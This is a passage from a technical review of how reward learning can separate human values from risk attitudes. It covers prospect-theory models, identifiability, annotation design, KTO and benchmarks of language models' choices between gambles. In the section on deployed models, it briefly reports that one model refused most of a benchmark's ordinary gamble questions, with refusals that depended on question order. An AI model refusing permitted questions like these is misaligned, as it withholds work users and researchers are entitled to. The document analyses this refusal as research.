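Tung and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing actions instead of clips. Their simulated robot moves through corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces, and can take seven actions, such as stopping, slowing down or turning left. The simulation runs each action 50 times, and these 50 results form a lottery. The true reward is a weighted sum of five features that describe each result: the robot's smallest distance from a pedestrian (weight 0.10), how far it made pedestrians deviate (−0.20), its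 progress towards the goal (0.30), the smoothness of its path (0.05) and the number of collisions (−0.25).

Artificial annotators, or "teachers", then compare pairs of actions. One teacher follows expected utility, one follows cumulative prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates, and one has stronger versions of the same risk attitudes. Two learners train on each teacher's choices. One assumes the teacher follows expected utility, and the other estimates the parameters of prospect theory together with the reward weights.

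Over five random seeds, the learner whose model matched the teacher had the lower average regret. With the prospect-theory teachers, the matching learner kept improving as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With the expected-utility teacher, the prospect-theory learner did worse. Tung and colleagues attribute this to its extra parameters, which take more data to estimate. With enough data it should catch up, because expected utility is a special case of its model.

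Regret here is the difference in value between the teacher's choice and the learner's choice in a new scene, so a learner can have the right reward and still have high regret. Consider a fast action with a 95 percent chance of a reward of 1 and a 5 percent chance of −10, and a slow action with a certain reward of 0.3. A learner that knew these rewards exactly and maximized their average would choose the fast action, which averages 0.45. A teacher with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters values the fast action at about −1.1 and the slow one at 0.35, and chooses the slow one. By the teacher's valuation, the learner's regret is large. A learner that wrongly estimated the reward of the bad outcome as −16 would choose the slow action and have no regret.

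The experiment therefore shows that the right choice model helps a learner reproduce a teacher's decisions, but not that the learner separated the teacher's values from their risk attitude. Tung and colleagues knew the true weights and could have compared them with the learned ones, but they report only regret. They also used no human data, and say that tests with people remain to be done. Such tests would have to present the odds differently, since nobody will watch 50 runs of each action. Even 50 runs would miss many rare accidents. If an action causes a collision once in 500 attempts, about 90 percent of sets of 50 runs contain no collision.

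### What the comparisons leave open

The formula in this experiment also limits what any amount of data could reveal. An action's value is

$$V(A) = \sum_i \pi_i\, v\big(\theta \cdot \phi(o_i) - r_0\big)$$

where $\phi(o_i)$ lists the features of outcome $o_i$, $\theta$ contains the five reward weights, $r_0$ is the reference point, and $\pi_i$ is the outcome's rank-dependent weight. The function $v$ raises gains to the power $a$, and raises losses to the power $b$ and multiplies them by the loss-aversion factor $\lambda$. Both of the prospect-theory teachers have $a = b$.

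Let the reference point be zero, and multiply every reward weight by the same positive number $c$. Gains remain gains and the outcomes keep their ranks, so the $\pi_i$ don't change. Because the exponents are equal, every value is multiplied by $c^a$. The chance of choosing A over B becomes

$$\sigma\big(\beta\, c^a\,[V(A) - V(B)]\big)$$

and dividing $\beta$ by $c^a$ restores the original choices. With an exponent of 0.88, a teacher with doubled reward weights is indistinguishable from one whose $\beta$ is 1.84 times as large. The comparisons can therefore identify only the direction of $\theta$, meaning the ratios between its weights. For a robot that maximizes average reward, the direction is enough, because it determines how much progress is worth one collision.

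The problem is more serious when the exponents are unequal, because the estimate of loss aversion then depends on the unit of reward. Multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies gains by $c^a$ and losses by $c^b$, and we can cancel the difference by changing $\lambda$ to $\lambda c^{a-b}$. Suppose someone has exponents of 0.7 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and a $\lambda$ of 1 when we count money in dollars. If we count the same money in cents, $\lambda$ has to be about 0.4 to describe the same choices. A learned reward has no natural unit, or even a familiar one like the dollar.

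The model also treats the bend in $v$ as part of the risk attitude, although it may only mean that a person cares less about each additional meter of distance from pedestrians. Even an accurate estimate of $a$ would not resolve this ambiguity, which Lazzati and Metelli's model also has.

### Identifiable and estimable

An identifiable quantity is estimable in practice only if the data we can collect determine it closely enough to be useful. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) shows that a quantity can be identifiable but far from estimable in this sense.

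Helzner's simulated people choose by expected utility with logistic noise. Of the three possible outcomes, the worst has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, so only the middle one's utility is unknown. The options have no stated odds, so people form beliefs about each option from its features. An option's expected utility multiplies these beliefs by utilities, so a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other, which makes beliefs and utilities hard to tell apart from people's choices.

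Choices between lotteries with stated odds should help, since they don't depend on beliefs. Helzner proves that these choices determine both the middle utility and the amount of choice noise if the lotteries differ enough. He then used 100 simulated datasets to compare a set of 50 choices in which no option had stated odds with a set of 50 in which half of the choices were between lotteries with stated odds. The stated odds narrowed the uncertainty interval for the utilities by 0.8 percent and did not detectably reduce the error of the estimates.

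Noise explains much of this. Helzner drew the parameter that corresponds to $\beta$ from a distribution with a median of 1. At that level, a simulated person who can have the best outcome for certain or the worst outcome for certain picks the best one only 73 percent of the time. Helzner's lotteries were also not designed to be as informative as possible. He suggests offering the middle outcome for certain against an even chance of the best or the worst. If the middle utility is near one half and we already know $\beta$, then $n$ such choices give an estimate with a standard error of about

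$$\frac{2}{\beta\sqrt{n}}$$

The utility is identifiable at both $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, but noisier choices at $\beta = 1$ make the estimate less precise. With 25 choices, the standard error is 0.04 at $\beta = 10$ and 0.4 at $\beta = 1$, which is nearly useless for a number between 0 and 1. A standard error of 0.05 requires 16 choices at $\beta = 10$ and 1,600 at $\beta = 1$.

More data can't help when a model's parameters can't be identified. Helzner also applied the method to language models' choices among 30 insurance claims, each described by 32 features. The model fitted to these choices had 64 free parameters for beliefs, but 30 claims give at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. Many different beliefs would therefore fit equally well, however often the language models answered.

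A common check on statistical methods doesn't reveal either problem. Researchers repeatedly draw a true parameter value, simulate data from it and test whether the intervals contain that value as often as they should. Helzner's intervals passed this check for each parameter, but intervals can pass and still be too wide to be useful.

The tradeoff method has the same difficulty. Of the two people who price an even chance of 100 dollars at 30 dollars, the one with linear utility answers 123, 147 and 170, and the one with diminishing value answers 124, 150 and 177. We can tell them apart only by detecting that the second person's steps grow by about 4 dollars.

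If each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, which is modest for amounts of this size, the difference between the first and last steps has a standard deviation of about 7 dollars. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand and we choose the one that fits better, we will be right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

A longer chain works much better. After ten answers, the two people have reached 333 and 426 dollars, and the growth of the steps identifies the right explanation 96 percent of the time. Reaching the same accuracy with three-step chains would take about 35 chains, or 105 answers. The advantage shrinks if errors grow with the amounts. With errors of 4 percent of each answer, one ten-step chain gives the right explanation about 82 percent of the time.

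### Parameters that compensate for each other

Psychologists routinely test their methods by parameter recovery, in which they simulate people with known parameters, fit a model to the choices, and compare the fitted parameters with the known ones. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, did this for prospect theory and found that, without certain constraints, unequal exponents can produce loss aversion without the model's loss-aversion parameter. With the exponents of 0.7 and 0.9 from above and $\lambda = 1$, a loss of 100 dollars counts 2.5 times as much as a gain of 100. Later researchers have often forced the exponents to be equal, which makes $\lambda$ easier to estimate but assumes that this is true of people.

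The simplest test of loss aversion asks people to accept or reject an even chance of winning $G$ or losing $L$. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, reject it as a measure for individuals. The formula shows one reason. With equal exponents, a person accepts when

$$\frac{G}{L} > \left(\lambda\,\frac{w^{-}(0.5)}{w^{+}(0.5)}\right)^{1/a}$$

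so, apart from the noise, the answers reveal a single number, the ratio at which the person starts to accept. If both weights are equal and that ratio is 2, then $\lambda$ may be 2 with linear value, or 1.41 with an exponent of 0.5. Leaving out gambles that mix gains and losses is worse still. *Theory as data compression* (2026) has no such gambles in its tests, and so drops $\lambda$ from the model altogether.

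In practice, the curvature of value is also hard to separate from noise. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, fitted prospect theory to the choices of 64 real people, who each answered 138 lottery questions in each of two sessions. The group-level estimates of the exponent and $\beta$ were correlated at −0.92. A higher exponent increases the differences in value between options, and a lower $\beta$ can offset this. For example, if two gambles are worth 50 and 40 dollars to someone, the gap between their values is five times as large with an exponent of 0.8 as with 0.5, so dividing $\beta$ by five gives the same choice probability.

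This problem also occurs outside prospect theory. *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, 2022) examines it in a wider range of cognitive models. Because of it, a reward learner that handles probability weighting perfectly can still misestimate how quickly value diminishes when people choose carelessly.

A common remedy is to estimate everyone together and pull unusual individuals' estimates towards the group average. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, use information about the population to choose between parameter values that fit one person about equally well. They found that this made individual estimates significantly more reliable. Nilsson and colleagues also recovered the true parameters somewhat more accurately this way.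 But Scheibehenne and Pachur point out that the simulated people in that study all had the same parameters, which favors this method.

Results among real people were mixed. Pooled estimates changed less between sessions in absolute terms. But in a rival model that Scheibehenne and Pachur also fitted, pooling lowered the correlation between people's noise parameters in the two sessions from 0.74 to 0.29. Pooled and separate estimates predicted second-session choices about equally well, so predictive accuracy could not show which estimates were right.

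Breaking ties this way could be harmful when an AI system acts for an individual. If all we know about the two people above is their 30-dollar answer, using the population average might give both an exponent of 0.8 and a $w(0.5)$ of 0.38, which also fits that answer. That would overstate how fast value diminishes for one person and understate it for the other.

Recovery also depends on the person's utility exponent. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, simulated 300 people answering the same 200 questions, a third each with exponents of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The estimates were most precise for 0.8 and much more scattered for 0.2. Prizes of 50 and 100 dollars have utilities of 23 and 40 with an exponent of 0.8, but only 2.2 and 2.5 with an exponent of 0.2, so noise easily obscures the difference at 0.2. Choosing questions to suit low exponents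 made the estimates for those exponents more precise, but made the estimates for 0.8 slightly worse.

In a further test, Sloman and colleagues estimated the exponent and the weighting curve together, although every gamble had a single prize and otherwise paid nothing. Such choices normally determine $u$ and $w$ only up to a common power. The simulation could separate them because it assumed a formula with one parameter,

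$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

which always gives a probability of 37 percent its true weight. Raising $w$ to a power breaks that rule, so the formula excludes the alternatives. The simulated people obeyed the formula by design, as did the assumed noise. For real people who don't obey it, the same method could return precise but wrong estimates of both curves.

More flexible formulas reduce that danger, but Balcombe and Fraser (2025) warn in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods* that a model can quickly become weakly identified, or not identified at all, as its curves become more flexible. They add that researchers often impose restrictions with little or no justification, probably to make the models workable. Their design includes lotteries with three payoffs because these reveal more about probability weighting.

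### Choosing the next question

Most preference datasets contain whatever pairs of answers the system happened to produce. A learner that chooses its questions can learn more from each answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one choice gives about the gap between two options is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of choosing the first. A question on which a person would choose one option 99 percent of the time reveals only 4 percent as much about the gap as a question on which they are evenly split.

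To separate values from risk attitudes, we must also ask a question for which the competing explanations predict different choices. We could offer the 30-dollar person a choice between a 90 percent chance of 100 dollars and 65 dollars for sure. Under diminishing value, the gamble is worth 83 dollars to them, so they take it. Under pessimistic weighting, with the formula and parameter used earlier, it is worth 50 dollars, so they take the sure amount.

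*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) automates this search. Its simulated person judges a risky loss by a mixture of its average and the average of its worst cases. The learner keeps a list of possible cost functions and risk attitudes, and one version of the method looks for the question that best separates the two leading candidates. For example, one person might look only at the worst fifth of cases and another at the worst half. A choice between a 50 percent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 20 percent chance of losing 100 would separate them. The average losses in the worst fifth of cases are 50 and 100 dollars, so the first person prefers to risk the 50. In the worst half they are 50 and 40, so the second person prefers to risk the 100.

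Cheng and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, for any two candidates there is a question that separates them. The proof requires outcomes with at least three different costs, the same minimum as in Abdellaoui's method. In a simulation with 36 candidates, identifying the right candidate took up to 5,000 rounds with random questions and was much faster when the questions were deliberately chosen.

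This was an easy version of the problem, though, because the simulated person never made a mistake and the three cost functions on the list assigned the same costs, 0, 0.5 and 1, to the outcomes in different orders. The learner had to find out which outcome was worst, but not how far apart the outcomes were in value. Values and risk attitudes are hardest to separate when those distances are unknown.

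Cheng and colleagues also tried leaving the person's true risk attitude off the list of candidates. The learner then settled on the closest candidate and treated it as correct, which could mislead a developer. For example, a person with linear utility and the weighting curve $w(p) = p^{1.74}$ would also value the 90 percent gamble at 83 dollars. If the list contained only the two earlier explanations, the learner would wrongly infer from one choice that each extra dollar matters less to this person.

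*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning* (2022) uses simulated choosers to study the bias that can result from selecting questions in this way. For example, if a learner's model treats expected utility as certain, questions that test for probability weighting appear uninformative, so the learner may never select the ones that would show the model is wrong. Developers could reduce this risk by choosing some questions independently of the model, or by repeating tradeoff questions with different reference amounts.

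The most informative question therefore depends on which assumptions we trust. The table compares four ways to tell whether diminishing value or pessimistic weighting explains the answer of the person who said 30 dollars. We assume that this answer is exact, that each new answer has an error with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, and that the two explanations are equally likely beforehand.

| Question | Answers needed | Chance of picking the right explanation | Formula it relies on |
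|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a 90% chance of 100 dollars | 1 | Over 99% | Weighting curve |
| Price of a 50% chance of 100 dollars, otherwise 50 | 1 | 79% | Utility curve |
| Tradeoff chain with three steps | 3 | 62% | None |
| Tradeoff chain with ten steps | 10 | 96% | None |

Changing the odds produces by far the largest difference, but only if we know the shape of the weighting curve between 50 and 90 percent. If we don't, the long chain is the safest of the four for money. For chatbot answers, the closest equivalent is Abdellaoui's method, which adjusts the odds instead of the outcomes.

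## What annotation data and deployed models show

Every method that separates values from risk attitudes needs choices between lotteries whose odds are stated or at least held fixed, but annotators usually see two finished texts and no odds.

### What annotators compare

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *KTO* that the standard academic datasets record which of two texts someone preferred. Like the rankings by OpenAI's contractors, such data can't identify a weighting function. Some prompts mention odds, as when a user asks whether to accept a bet. But to separate $u$ from $w$, a developer would need the same outcomes at several odds, which ordinary prompts rarely supply.

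The instructions also affect whose risk attitude the data could contain. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom say what role annotators play. An annotator may stand in for the developer, so that the right answer is whatever the developer would have said. They may give evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may have a say of their own, as one member of a representative panel.

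Suppose an annotator is comparing a bold investment plan with a safe one. If asked "Which best fits company policy?", one of Coyne's examples, they will report how cautious they expect the company to be. If asked what most people would want, they will guess. Only a question about their own preference prompts them to apply their own attitude to risk. A developer who checks the answers against in-house labels and drops annotators who disagree will shift the data back towards the company's attitude.

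### Surgery or waiting

A patient asks a chatbot whether to have an operation, and an annotator compares two answers, one recommending the operation and the other recommending waiting. The annotator can read both answers in full, but the first recommends a lottery. The operation may cure the patient or fail, and the annotator has to supply the odds.

Give a cure a utility of 1, a failed operation 0, and life in the present condition $m$. An annotator who thinks the operation succeeds with probability $q$ prefers waiting when

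$$m > w(q)$$

One click depends on three unknowns. Suppose the operation really succeeds 90 percent of the time, and three annotators all choose waiting. Only the second annotator distorts probabilities, following Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve for gains.

| Annotator | $m$ | Believed chance of success | Weight of that chance | Stated chance at which they would choose the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
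| Content with the present condition | 0.95 | 90% | 0.90 | 95% |
| Pessimistic about good odds | 0.80 | 90% | 0.71 | 95% |
| Mistaken about the operation | 0.80 | 70% | 0.70 | 80% |

The reward model gets the same label from all three annotators, and a chatbot trained on it will recommend waiting. This is bad advice by the third annotator's own standards, since they would choose the operation if they knew the true odds.

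Stating in the answer that the operation succeeds 90 percent of the time would fix that, provided the annotator believes it. The other two would still choose waiting, and both would switch to the operation at about 95 percent, so questions of this form can't tell them apart. A question about a much sicker patient could distinguish them. Treatment X gives a 10 percent chance of staying in the present condition, treatment Y gives an 8 percent chance of a cure, and both otherwise fail. The first annotator prefers X and would need a 9.5 percent chance of a cure to switch. The second prefers Y and would do so at any chance of a cure above 6.4 percent. Even this test depends on the shape of the second annotator's weighting function. If it were $w(p) = p^{4.35}$, the second annotator would agree with the first on every question here, and only something like Abdellaoui's chains would separate them.

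The comparison also doesn't score the outcomes. The reward model learns to score advice to wait above advice to operate for this patient, without having to assign a value to a failed operation. If a new technique raises the success rate to 99 percent, the old score doesn't show how much the advice should change.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators and question to suit each one. Here, surgeons might estimate the odds while patients compare the outcomes. The developer would still have to measure how patients weigh those odds.

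### Whether the answers are stable

The three annotators in the table have definite views, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotators don't, and that developers should check for this before debating how to combine people's preferences. They used two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful a prompt was. The researchers looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

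By that standard, 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their pairs. Both PRISM figures can be right only if annotators with many pairs were far more consistent than the rest.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot from whatever came to mind. All 44 cases were already known to be inconsistent, so the 25 don't imply that 57 percent of all annotations are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues count an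 inconsistency as a non-attitude when the text gives no plausible basis for a preference, and then report that inconsistencies about generic texts were all non-attitudes.

The results on wording are more relevant to risk. PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. When an annotator rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. One annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

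Inconsistent annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing these annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased in one direction, so averaging won't remove it. Some of this may be arithmetic, though, because someone who gives almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers did not test whether filtering annotators produces a better reward model.

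These are ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people may well be more consistent when they choose between two answers, especially if one is clearly better. Contested questions are harder, and advice about risk is often contested. An annotator who picks the operation half the time may have weighed the options carefully and found them equal, or may have no view at all. The Bradley–Terry model represents both cases as a reward gap of zero. Varying the odds would distinguish them. With $m = 0.8$, $\beta = 10$ and no probability weighting, someone who is evenly split at a stated 80 percent chance of success would choose the operation 87 percent of the time at 99 percent, while someone without a view would still choose it about half the time.

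### Teaching annotators how to choose

A developer can try to make annotators fit the model instead of finding a better model of annotators. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50. People learned these values before comparing paths, so the researchers knew the true reward and could study how people turned it into choices.

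Some groups learned to judge a path by the points collected along it, and others by its regret, which is how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. In groups of about 40, displaying one of these numbers beside each path moved people's choices significantly towards that measure. Training people to calculate the number also shifted their choices towards it, in groups of 10. When people trained on one game and then judged another, only training on points still worked, perhaps because the regret training had tired people out.

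The wording of the question also had some effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards counting points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them only slightly towards regret.

One of the experiments involved chance, unlike the earlier work by Knox and colleagues. Tunnels sent the vehicle to another tunnel at random, so a good decision could end badly. Neither new question moved choices significantly towards its target. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly increased the weight they gave to the quality of the decision. All these results are tentative because each group had 10 people. In most of the experiments, though, the rewards learned from the altered choices produced good behavior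 more often.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they did not address risk aversion, but their results still bear on it because they changed people's choices while holding their values fixed. Someone who dislikes an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 can be trained to calculate that the bet averages 0.5 and to mark it as the better option. A learner that assumes people average outcomes will then interpret their answers correctly and infer a reward near 11 for winning. But the data will no longer show their dislike of the bet. A developer who fitted a weighting curve to these answers would find it nearly straight, which would reflect the training rather than the person's own attitude to risk. If the training wore off, the dislike would affect their answers again, and the learner would infer a lower reward for winning.

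So an interface can make values easier to learn while making risk attitudes harder to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest using this by collecting separate datasets with different questions, some about results and some about decisions. A winning lottery ticket is a better result than a losing one, even though buying a ticket may be a bad decision. For the surgery example, annotators would compare outcomes (cured, unchanged, worse) in one dataset and decisions with stated odds in the other. If the distances in the first dataset measured $m$, the second would reveal $w$.

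### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

One training method appears to have solved the problem already, since it takes its name from prospect theory. Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO, is the subject of the paper by Ethayarajh and colleagues. It trains a language model directly, with no separate reward model, on answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ it computes

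$$r = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is how much more likely the answer has become since training started. A reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall. Training then increases the value

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a desirable answer} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for an undesirable one} \end{cases}$$

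The logistic curve flattens at both ends, like the value curve in prospect theory. Let $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0$ and $\lambda_D = 1$. Raising $r$ from 0 to 10 for a desirable answer makes the answer about 22,000 times as likely and increases its value by 0.23. Raising $r$ from 40 to 50 increases its value by only 0.01, so training soon does little to make that answer more likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call $\beta$ the degree of risk aversion and use $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ for loss aversion. Developers set these numbers, usually to whatever gives the best test scores, rather than estimating them from people's choices. Both $\lambda$s are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion, and *KTO* recommends giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. Tversky and Kahneman's students weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The gains and losses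 in KTO are also changes in a model's own probabilities, which annotators neither see nor receive. For a similar reason, the method leaves out probability weighting.

The flattening does help. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1. This result is evidence about training, but it is little evidence about annotators. One explanation they give, which has nothing to do with risk, is that a curve that flattens ignores extreme examples, and those are often mislabeled. They also write that the curve for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

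In 2024, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), the most popular method for training directly on pairs, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Results since then are mixed. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), a Llama-3 model trained with KTO had a length-adjusted win rate of 4.3 percent against a strong baseline, compared with 9.4 percent for one trained with DPO. The two methods performed about equally with a Mistral model. In the programming tests in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), KTO did slightly better than DPO on five of seven measures. KTO remains in use, and Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documents a ready-made version. Training setups such as the one in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) keep both $\lambda$s at 1.

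Later variants use more of prospect theory but don't measure any more of it. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add a probability weighting curve and assume it has the same shape as for money. Their versions of KTO and DPO, trained on a fixed set of answers, did as well as methods that generate new answers during training, which usually do better. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapt the loss to robot control, using labels for safe and unsafe behavior. The developer again chooses the setting that determines the weights for the two labels.

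### How deployed models handle gambles

Researchers can offer gambles to a finished language model, as they do to people in laboratory experiments. The broadest attempt so far is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at the research organization Rethink Priorities. In the basic question, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed number of tokens, which the researchers vary. Because the guaranteed amounts increase in whole tokens, a model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 tokens.

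The certainty equivalents of OpenAI's full-size models moved towards that figure, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The table shows the results when the researchers told models who owned the tokens at stake.

| Model | Its own tokens | A human's tokens | Another AI's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
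| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Larger stakes made some models more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral for gambles with an average payoff of $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8 percent of the average payoff for certainty. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share given up rose from 10 to 24 percent. In realistic scenarios, most models were close to risk neutral in nearly all cases, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the thirteen scenarios.

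Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models according to the paper's own table, although the paper describes it as "substantially more stable than the other models". The table reports standard deviations and ranges of the certainty equivalent, so larger numbers mean less stability. When the researchers repeated the same question, Opus 5's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Showing Opus 5 the sure amounts one at a time instead of together changed its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, which is more than the difference between its choices for itself and for a human. The other three models' answers didn't change.

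Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their risk profiles because it refused too many of the questions to give a usable measurement. They interpret the refusals as extreme risk aversion, but some of their own evidence doesn't fit that interpretation. In a scenario about the model's own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first, whereas a dislike of risk would not depend on the order.

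Mikaelson and colleagues also say that they did not separate risk attitudes from utility. GPT-4.1's 7.57 tokens fit a utility function with an exponent of 0.71 and no probability weighting as well as they fit linear utility with $w(0.5) = 0.38$. Because every gamble had even odds, the data do not constrain the rest of the weighting curve, including its values at the small probabilities of disaster that matter most for safety.

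Opus 5's explanations show how much this matters. In one scenario a teachers' pension fund could have a sure return of 5.5 percent a year or an even chance of 12 or 2 percent. Opus 5 chose the sure return and wrote that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. That is a claim about the value of money, which would justify caution even for someone with no dislike of risk. In the autonomy scenario it wrote that it did not regard more autonomy as better, so the numbers in the question weren't its utilities in the first place. (A model's explanation may not reflect what actually produced its choice.)

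Models that pick the higher average are easier to interpret, and Mikaelson and colleagues treat this choice as strong evidence of risk neutrality unless each additional unit of a good is worth more than the last. Arithmetic seems to explain much of this behavior. Earlier OpenAI models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make averages easier to compare. Older models from most companies also calculated the averages, but more often chose based on the story instead. Among replies that followed the average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6, according to two AI judges. A habit of calculating averages when a question looks like a textbook problem may not carry over to a long task in which nobody states the odds.

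Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied a wider range of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had language models choose between pairs of described events and fitted a utility scale to their choice frequencies. They then added lotteries over the same events and compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The two agreed more closely in more capable models, even for some uncertain events without stated odds. So for those models, a scale based on choice frequencies also works roughly as a scale for gambles. Reward learning assumes the same about annotators, but this result doesn't show that people meet the assumption. It also leaves open why a model is cautious about money, because a curved $u$ is compatible with expected utility.

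A developer might want a model to adopt each user's risk attitude instead of having its own. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried this with 400 invented people, each described in a paragraph written by a language model. When asked directly, a small Llama model classified 94.5 percent of the women and 24.5 percent of the men as risk averse. When the same model chose between gambles on their behalf, the fitted prospect-theory parameters were almost identical for men and women. The researchers then used DPO to train models to prefer statements that matched each person's label, and report a significant improvement on the paper's complex tasks.

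But the labels came from the kind of direct question that had produced the 94.5 percent, so the training made the models' choices agree with their own stereotypes and used no real person's risk attitude. A label such as "risk averse" is also too coarse, because it doesn't distinguish loss aversion or pessimism about the odds from placing less value on extra money.

### From a model's choices back to its reward model

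It is tempting to read a model's caution as something it learned from cautious annotators. The standard training objective shows why this doesn't follow. At the optimum, the odds that the trained model takes a gamble are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{gamble})}{\pi(\text{sure})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{gamble})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{sure})}\; e^{\,[r(\text{gamble}) - r(\text{sure})]/\tau}$$

Suppose a trained model takes a gamble half the time and $\tau = 1$. The reward for gambling must be 2.2 points lower than the reward for the sure option if the starting model gambled 90 percent of the time, and 2.2 points higher if it gambled 10 percent of the time. The same behavior can therefore come from a reward model that penalizes the gamble or from one that favors it.

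The starting model has its own tendencies, learned from human writing about money and risk. Mikaelson and colleagues mention both these tendencies and caution from later safety training as possible reasons why some models become more cautious as stakes rise, but they can't tell which is right. Developers also add other training signals, such as the AI judges and safety penalty in Microsoft AI's training, or rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. Any of these could change how a model handles gambles, even if no annotator expressed a view on risk.

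Even a model that copied its reward model perfectly might not share the annotators' attitude to risk, because annotators rate answers rather than take the risks themselves. Someone who would never take an even bet with their own savings may still prefer the answer that calculates the expected value correctly. If many annotators do this, the model learns to recommend the option with the higher expected value, and its risk neutrality comes from their preference for correct arithmetic rather than from their own attitude to risk.

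A developer could run a more direct test on the reward model itself instead of the deployed model. The developer would give it two answers to the surgery question, one for operating and one for waiting, and raise the stated chance of success until the scores crossed. Outsiders usually can't do this, because the reward models behind commercial systems are private. If the scores crossed at 95 percent, the developer would know how cautious the learned reward was about this operation, but not whether the annotators were content with the present condition or pessimistic about good odds, because either would lead to the same number.

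## Whether a learned reward should keep human risk attitudes

A developer has to separate human values from risk attitudes if the system should pursue what people value but handle risk better than they do. If the goal is a system that chooses as people would, the two can stay mixed together, and the developer may not need to know why a reward model is cautious about an operation. Some economists deny that values and risk attitudes are distinct.

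### What utility means

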